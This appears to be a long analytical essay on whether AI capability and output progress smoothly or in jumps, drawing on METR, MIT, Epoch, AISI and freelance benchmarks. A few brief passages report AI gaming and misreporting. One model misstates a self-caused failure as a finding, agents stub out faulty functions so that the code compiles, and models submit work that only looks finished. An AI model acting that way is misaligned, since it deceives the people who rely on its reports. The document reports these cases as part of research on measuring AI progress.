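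The next models still exceeded most expectations. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours. In March, after correcting a statistical error, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That was already close to what the trend implied for December, although the interval is wide because only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR now warns that its older collection of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

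METR published a new collection with much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They also found that the models did worse on work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were asked to design new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

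One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success. That is easy when a computer can check a program or a proof, but hard when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the poor results didn't surprise him.

### Objections to the time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 26 models with a more flexible link between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI, and their model predicted unseen results better. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so some of the growth METR measured in the horizon, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may have taken little real improvement. But the fast pace continued at longer lengths. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon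 rose from 60 to 293 minutes, doubling about every four months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

Another reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), points out that METR averages only the successful attempts when it estimates how long a task takes humans. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, the task counts as three hours long. Taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR hired people who are systematically fast or slow, the horizons could also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon might be two hours or eleven.

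Errors like these barely affect the doubling time, which moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. In that case, the longest tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR estimated, and the true trend would be steeper.

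In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For recent models, he had to estimate METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

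A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If ordinary work followed the same trend 18 months late, METR's chart would still be a good guide to how fast things change. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October 2026, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. This is a bigger problem for the chart, but four months is a short period, and staff may also have started giving the models harder work.

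### The MIT study of job tasks

Mertens and colleagues at MIT started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote concrete assignments of about 150 words that contained all the information a model would need. They gave these assignments to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and asked for answers of no more than 700 words.

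People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's answer, and 9 means it is better than an average worker's. The raters also estimated how long the assignment would take a person. The results, revised in July 2026, cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

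Raters considered 60% of the answers good enough to use as they were, and 27% better than an average worker's. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the fitted curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of an acceptable answer. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero at 50% and rises without limit as *p* approaches 100%. Starting from the average of 60%, a task ten times longer has a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. In half of the 22 job families, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of length at all.

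The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore found little sign of "crashing waves", in which models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and described progress as a "rising tide". If this trend continues, models will complete most of these tasks at a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. The researchers call this an upper bound because they doubt that developers can keep increasing computing power at the same rate.

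### Why similar doubling times give different pictures

In the MIT study, the length of task that the best models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6. The doubling is this fast because the curve of success rate against task length is flat, so it doesn't contradict the rising tide, though it seems to. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.08, which is two percentage points near a 60% success rate.

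A rise in success rate from 60% to 70% is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, enough to offset 5.4 doublings of task length. Over the 15 months of the study, that is one doubling every 2.8 months, close to the figure the researchers report. The length of task that the best models could do 60% of the time grew from an hour and a half to about 65 hours, but a manager who kept assigning the same tasks would have seen only one more acceptable answer in ten.

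A time horizon is close to meaningless on such a flat curve. The average model in the study has a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. At the highest quality standard, the doubling time is even shorter, at 1.6 months, although the failure rate falls more slowly than at the lower standards. Mertens and colleagues warn about this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

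METR's curves are much steeper. The MIT study also fitted its formula to METR's data and found a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27. Curves for single models can be steeper still, as GPT-5's horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% imply a slope of about −1.9. The table shows what five doublings of the feasible task length would do to GPT-5's curve, based on those two horizons, and to the MIT study's average curve.

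| Task length | MIT, average model | MIT, five doublings later | METR, GPT-5 | METR, five doublings later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 76% | 89% | 99% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 71% | 56% | 96% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% | 65% | 17% | 77% |

On METR's tasks, the five doublings turn a model that usually fails at two-day jobs into one that usually succeeds, while on the MIT tasks they raise the success rate by eight to ten percentage points at every task length. Going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a fixed length takes a little under eight doublings on GPT-5's curve, or 28 months at METR's current pace. On the MIT curve, it takes 54 doublings, or 12 years at 2.7 months each.

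### Task types, graders and selection

The MIT researchers checked several possible reasons for the difference in slope. METR's collection includes very short tasks that models almost never fail, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers' estimates of task length are less accurate than timing the task, and such errors flatten a curve. But the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Combining many models into one curve can also flatten it, but the individual models' curves were much flatter than METR's too.

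Subject matter doesn't explain it either. Within the MIT data, the slope for computing and mathematical occupations is −0.29, close to the average. These tasks have the same form as the others in the study, in that the model gets all the facts in a short brief and writes one short answer. METR's agents, by contrast, have to find information, change files and work with the results of their earlier steps.

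Mertens and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In their model, one fatal error ruins the result, so the slope is steep if longer tasks have much longer chains of critical steps. A staff handbook may take a week to write, but one weak paragraph doesn't spoil the other chapters, whereas an early mistake in a program can stop everything after it from working. METR also leaves out long jobs that are really many short ones, while O\*NET has no such rule.

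The 700-word limit makes the longest tasks in the MIT study hard to interpret. Much of a week's work may consist of collecting information, talking to people and revising drafts, but the brief supplies the information and the model only has to write the final page or two. The researchers acknowledge that their design leaves out work with files, software and other people. They note that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the limit probably didn't constrain most of them.

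The grading method could also matter. An automatic test runs the program, while a rater reads an answer and may miss a wrong figure that would cause trouble later. Suppose raters accept a third of the bad answers and reject a fifth of the good ones. If true success fell from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, the ratings would show a fall from 75% to 38%, a gentler decline that looks much more like a tide. The researchers expect rating errors to have little effect on their estimates, but nobody has measured how often the raters were wrong. Automatic tests can also pass work that a colleague would send back.

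Both studies are limited by how they selected tasks. METR chose tasks with a clear goal that a computer can score, which are also the tasks developers find easiest to train on. The MIT study kept only tasks that a model seemed likely to help with and could complete in text alone, so its 60% doesn't apply to office work in general. Both studies also give the model all the information it needs, which employers often don't.

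Neither curve shows whether change is sudden for an individual worker, because both average over many tasks. Suppose each of 100 workers does a different task, and models always fail at 40 of the tasks and always succeed at the other 60. If a new model masters ten of the 40, the average success rate rises from 60% to 70%, the same increase as in the MIT study. Ten workers would see models go from always failing at their task to always succeeding, and the rest would see no change. The average could also rise this much if models became ten percentage points more likely to succeed at every task. GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of METR's tasks and always fails at another third, which suggests that progress on those tasks falls somewhere between these two patterns.

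The MIT researchers conclude that AI is unlikely to go abruptly from poor to better than human on a narrow set of tasks within a year. Their evidence supports this for whole occupations and for groups of tasks of similar length. It is weaker for single tasks, so a specialist who does one task all day could still be surprised.

### Has progress sped up?

Even a smooth trend can mislead forecasters if its slope changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a natural place to look for such a change because it doesn't depend on any single set of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on it and GPT-5 about 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for a speed-up: this index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

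It's easy to fit a bent line to past scores, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted later ones. They tested eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, such as June 2024, and measured its errors over the next six months. Then they added the next model and repeated the process.

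On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line. Two lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Developers introduced several changes within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, and the test can't separate their effects.

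WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models much for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are based heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The MIT researchers studied broader office tasks and found a steady trend, but their data cover only 15 months of frontier models and end in 2025.

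Any such test depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, because capability has no natural unit, claims of exponential progress or of a slowdown lack a firm basis. An acceleration found on three measures built in different ways is harder to dismiss as an effect of one scale, though these three overlap in subject matter.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

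Developers see their own models before the public does, so a speed-up could show first inside their companies. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

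The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only some of the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

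Readers can't check the case in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

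A faster rise in the index could reflect a lasting change of pace or a single jump. Suppose the index rises by 15 points in a normal year and one unusually strong model adds another 6. The year's total is 21 points, or 1.4 times the normal rate, but the next year's may return to 15. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family, could have been such a model. By Anthropic's figures, its leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview came out 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to about five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed it, was only about one point above the old line.

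Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule that out, because they keep improving faster than the old trend. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in several ways and reports in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. The acceleration would then be real but smaller than the headline figure, and part of the gain would have come all at once.

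METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what this would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

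Cotra's calculation assumes that capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If their labour and that compute contribute equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Cotra settles on a speed-up of about tenfold for each researcher, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

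If AI really multiplies researchers' work by that much, better models will help produce still better ones, and extending the past trend would underestimate future progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and it may not carry over to more complex work. In METR's November trial, the models failed completely at designing useful tests of AI, which is a normal part of AI research.

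The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the earlier pace, if AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true value as plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the public data can't show whether the true figure was above or below 2.

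## Observed cases of AI finishing whole projects

Averages over hundreds of tasks can't show when AI first became able to finish a particular kind of job. Better evidence comes from giving successive models the same projects and counting how many each completes. Researchers have done this with freelance work, office research and a computer security exercise. Some of the most striking reports describe single achievements in software and mathematics, but usually nobody knows how close the previous model would have come.

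### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. One client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover. Another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone.

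The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent automated six of its 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose to 15.8% in under eight months.

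| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | earlier |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 | earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | newer |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | newer |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | newer |

The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 reflects both a better model and a better setup. In the newer setup, agents could use a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and work on each project for up to 24 hours. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it passed or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this criticism improved the results.

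The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both models had the same tools. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but its tokens also cost more. The 18-project difference between them is unlikely to be chance, but the five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 easily could be.

Whether this was a jump depends on the scale. The best rate rose sixfold in eight months, but each step only roughly doubled it, from 2.5% to 4.2%, 8.3% and then 15.8%. In log-odds, the whole rise is about 2.0, and the same gain over the next eight months would take the best agent to 58%. Steady progress could therefore take agents from completing almost no freelance projects to completing most of them in 16 months, though the pace may not hold.

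Project length would not have helped predict which projects AI completed first, so the time-horizon approach doesn't work here. Success rates were flat or even slightly higher on projects that took the professionals longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

The benchmark also nearly produced a false jump. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on four earlier models, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3% from human evaluators. The judge was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. Anyone relying on it would have seen the pass rate jump from 3% to 18% in one round of releases. Newer models produce work that looks better than it is, and the judge couldn't operate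 the professional software well enough to detect this. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

The best agent fails on 84% of projects, so most clients would still be disappointed with it. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were rounded off, and the evaluators did not accept it as finished work.

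### Research tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work by listing the requirements it would hold an employee to and counting how many the model meets. Unlike a pass rate, this count shows how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI agents for *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test in October to a wider range of regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two models roughly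 tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models Hong tested met the full standard on any task.

High partial scores with no completions are roughly what you would expect if a task has many requirements. Suppose a task has ten, and a model meets each one independently. With a 65% chance of meeting each requirement, the model would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it would do so about 14% of the time, and at 93% about half the time. By that reasoning, one or two good model releases might greatly change the work of Epoch AI's staff.

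But the unmet requirements are probably the hardest ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. An employee would have to redo the whole analysis, so the parts that GPT-6 Astra got right were of little use.

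Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. It also partly automated that step in its daily work, a small but real case of people handing over a job once AI became good enough. The zero in the results therefore partly reflects how Epoch AI selected the tasks. If testers drop a task whenever a model masters it, the share of tasks done to the full standard will stay near zero however many jobs AI takes over.

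The result also depends on which standard the testers use. When two Claude models analysed a data centre, their work met the standard Hong would expect of a contractor, but not of an employee. A firm that normally hires contractors for such work could already have switched to the models.

### Steps done and runs finished in a simulated network exercise

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI records how many of the 32 steps a model completes and whether it finishes them all. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and The Decoder reports the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026.

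| Model | Computing budget | Average steps out of 32 | Average share of steps | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million tokens | 1.7 | 5% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million tokens | 9.8 | 31% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | larger | 16 | 50% | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | larger | 22 | 69% | 3 of 10 |

From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the average share of steps completed rose by 19 percentage points, continuing the earlier climb. The share of runs that finished rose from zero to three in ten. A defender who cares only about complete takeovers would have seen no change for 18 months, then a substantial one within about two months.

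Some of that contrast comes from the length of the exercise. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, about 22% of runs would finish with an average of 16 steps, and about 46% with an average of 22. The completion rate would therefore have roughly doubled, but the observed rate rose from zero. This suggests that the later steps are harder than the earlier ones or that runs tend to get stuck in the same places. Ten runs are too few to measure the completion rate precisely.

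Forecasts of when a model would finish all 32 steps depended heavily on how the trend was extrapolated. At the fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average had risen by about 0.45 steps a month. If Opus 4.6's average of 16 had kept rising at that pace, it would have reached 32 in early 2029. The average at the fixed budget had also doubled about every seven months, and one more doubling would have taken Opus 4.6's 16 to 32 by September 2026. Both trend lines pass through the same two end points. The faster one was much closer to what happened, although some runs can finish long before the average reaches 32. The best single run gave a better warning than the average, since by February one run had already completed 22 steps, which Mythos Preview then managed on average.

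AISI has since built harder exercises. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest one, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' security safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers could get from them.

GPT-5.6 Sol never finished this exercise and GPT-6 Astra always did, but their benchmark scores differ only slightly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-6 Astra at 166. GPT-5, released about 13 months before GPT-6 Astra, scores about 150, so at the average rate of progress over that period, a four-point gain takes around three months.

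### The change in coding agents around December 2025

Programmers have no comparable table of steps and completions, only their memories of when they changed their habits. Karpathy switched to agents in December 2025, the month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. That model may have been the first one good enough for his work, even though its time horizon fitted the trend since 2023.

Other heavy users remember different dates, which is evidence against the models themselves having crossed a general threshold that month. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes three jumps within a year. The first came with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. After that, he went from just using AI to building an agent that works while he sleeps. The second came in June with Fable 5, which had more knowledge and needed fewer corrections,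 and the third came in early September with GPT-6 Astra. *An AI Odyssey* also describes more than one round of improvement.

These dates fit better with users having different thresholds for finding AI useful than with a single sudden jump in capability. They also fall on or just after releases, which is when steady progress reaches customers.

A user may also notice a large gain in one skill that barely changes an average score. Jozefiak considers GPT-6 Astra "a generation ahead at using my computer" compared with Fable 5.1. The two models are only two points apart on Epoch AI's overall index, and Lee found that Astra trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Jozefiak's agent needed to be good at operating a computer, which neither score measures directly.

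These accounts show that some experienced users felt a sudden change while the measured trend was steady. They aren't evidence of how common the experience was, because people who felt a sudden change are more likely to write about it than people whose use of AI grew gradually over two years.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents took 11 days to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. It might have taken the team even longer, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because other programmers keep adding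 features to the old version.

Sumner created Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. He works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 agents then worked through all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each translation, and two others looked for faults, seeing only the new code and not the writer's reasoning. The reviewers caught errors in code that looked plausible and would have run, including one that freed the same piece of memory twice.

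When the agents had translated every file, none of the program worked. It had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. In the first full test run, 972 test files had failures. Two days later only 23 did, and on the eleventh day every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports. Measured by lines translated, the job would have looked nearly finished in the first days, but there was no working program until the end.

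The change was abrupt for Sumner. He had ruled out a rewrite because it would have meant a year without improvements for users, and he didn't expect the experiment to succeed. But nobody gave the same job to Opus 4.6 with the same 64 agents, reviewers and instructions, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the new model and how much from the method.

The job also suited agents unusually well. Unlike most projects, it started with a finished original to copy. The files averaged about 370 lines, so each translation was a small task, and the old code specified exactly what the new code had to do. Bun's tests, which make about a million checks, are written in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged. This is the situation described earlier, in which splitting a long project helps because someone can verify the parts.

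The agents also needed some correction, and Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. Early on, they undid each other's changes in the shared files. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He corrected the instructions instead of the code, which takes far less time but still requires an expert who can tell what has gone wrong.

The released Fable 5 failed on 84% of the freelance projects. The same generation of model that helped translate half a million lines of code could not design an acceptable ring. Whether an agent can finish a project depends little on the project's size and more on whether the agent can check its work along the way. There is also a selection effect, because companies have more reason to publish an account like Sumner's than to describe a failed rewrite.

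### Open problems in mathematics

The sharpest change came in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the pace of the previous record, which was four in a year. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal models.

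A year and a half earlier, AI had barely touched research mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected that so soon, but Olympiad problems have known answers. For comparison, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years before.

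Forecasters predicted the direction of progress correctly, but its scale still surprised professional mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a set of unsolved problems as a benchmark, said AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. It based this on the trend: models had gone from struggling with school mathematics in mid-2024 to solving problems meant for top experts by the end of 2025. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

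Such reactions come from people who chose to send one in. The release date also exaggerates the suddenness, because OpenAI published on one day what its model may have found over a longer time. djbinder's count is more reliable on both points because it covers six months of work and ranks problems by mentions, so no AI company picked them for being easy.

AI does more than find counterexamples, where a single case settles the question. In djbinder's count of the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) finds about the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

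OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on about 9% of them. Of the 372 results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000, which is still little for a problem that had resisted experts for years.

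A low success rate is enough in mathematics because a wrong proof does little harm once someone has found the error, and a computer can do much of the checking. About 42% of the results came with proofs that a computer had verified. If an earlier model could solve one in a thousand of the same problems, it would have produced four results from 4,000 attempts, and few people would have paid for the other 3,996. A gradual rise from 0.1% to 9% would then look like a field transformed within months. Nobody has published such a figure for an earlier model, so this explanation is possible but not established.

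The list also creates a threshold. Mathematicians remove a problem as soon as they solve it, so everyone who has tried the remaining problems has failed. A model that improves steadily from the level of a student to that of a professor will solve almost nothing on the list. Once it is slightly better than the people who tried, in at least some respects, many problems become solvable at around the same time. Benchmarks with known answers, such as the Olympiad, had already shown the earlier improvement.

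The effect outside mathematics has been much smaller so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering, but the speedup is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He has no doubt that the new ideas would lead to practical applications once mathematicians understood them. Understanding them will take people some time, unless they leave that work to AI as well.

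## What statistics on output and productivity show

A jump in what models can do need not produce a jump in output. A mathematical proof is finished once someone has checked it, but most organisations need several more steps before new work is worth anything to a customer. Programming is the best field in which to look for a jump in output, because programmers adopted AI early, many of them describe sudden changes, and their tools record almost everything they do.

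### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. Fortune reports that they expected AI to speed up their work, but it slowed them down. A later update, METR (2026), puts the slowdown at 19%, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39%. The tools of that time are long out of date, so the result is now mainly useful as a baseline.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

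METR doesn't trust these estimates, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

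The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. If models became good enough for some kind of work in late 2025, developers would have stopped submitting that work, and the average would not have shown the change. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how large it was.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the dashboard might add little to the project. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These estimates rise steadily,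 but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points.

### Code written and software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of ordinary work instead. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active non-user from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits, which are small sets of saved changes. They worked on about 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

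The gains shrink at almost every stage between writing code and publishing a program. In the table, a pull request is a proposed code change that is ready for review.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
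| Releases | +10% | +20% |

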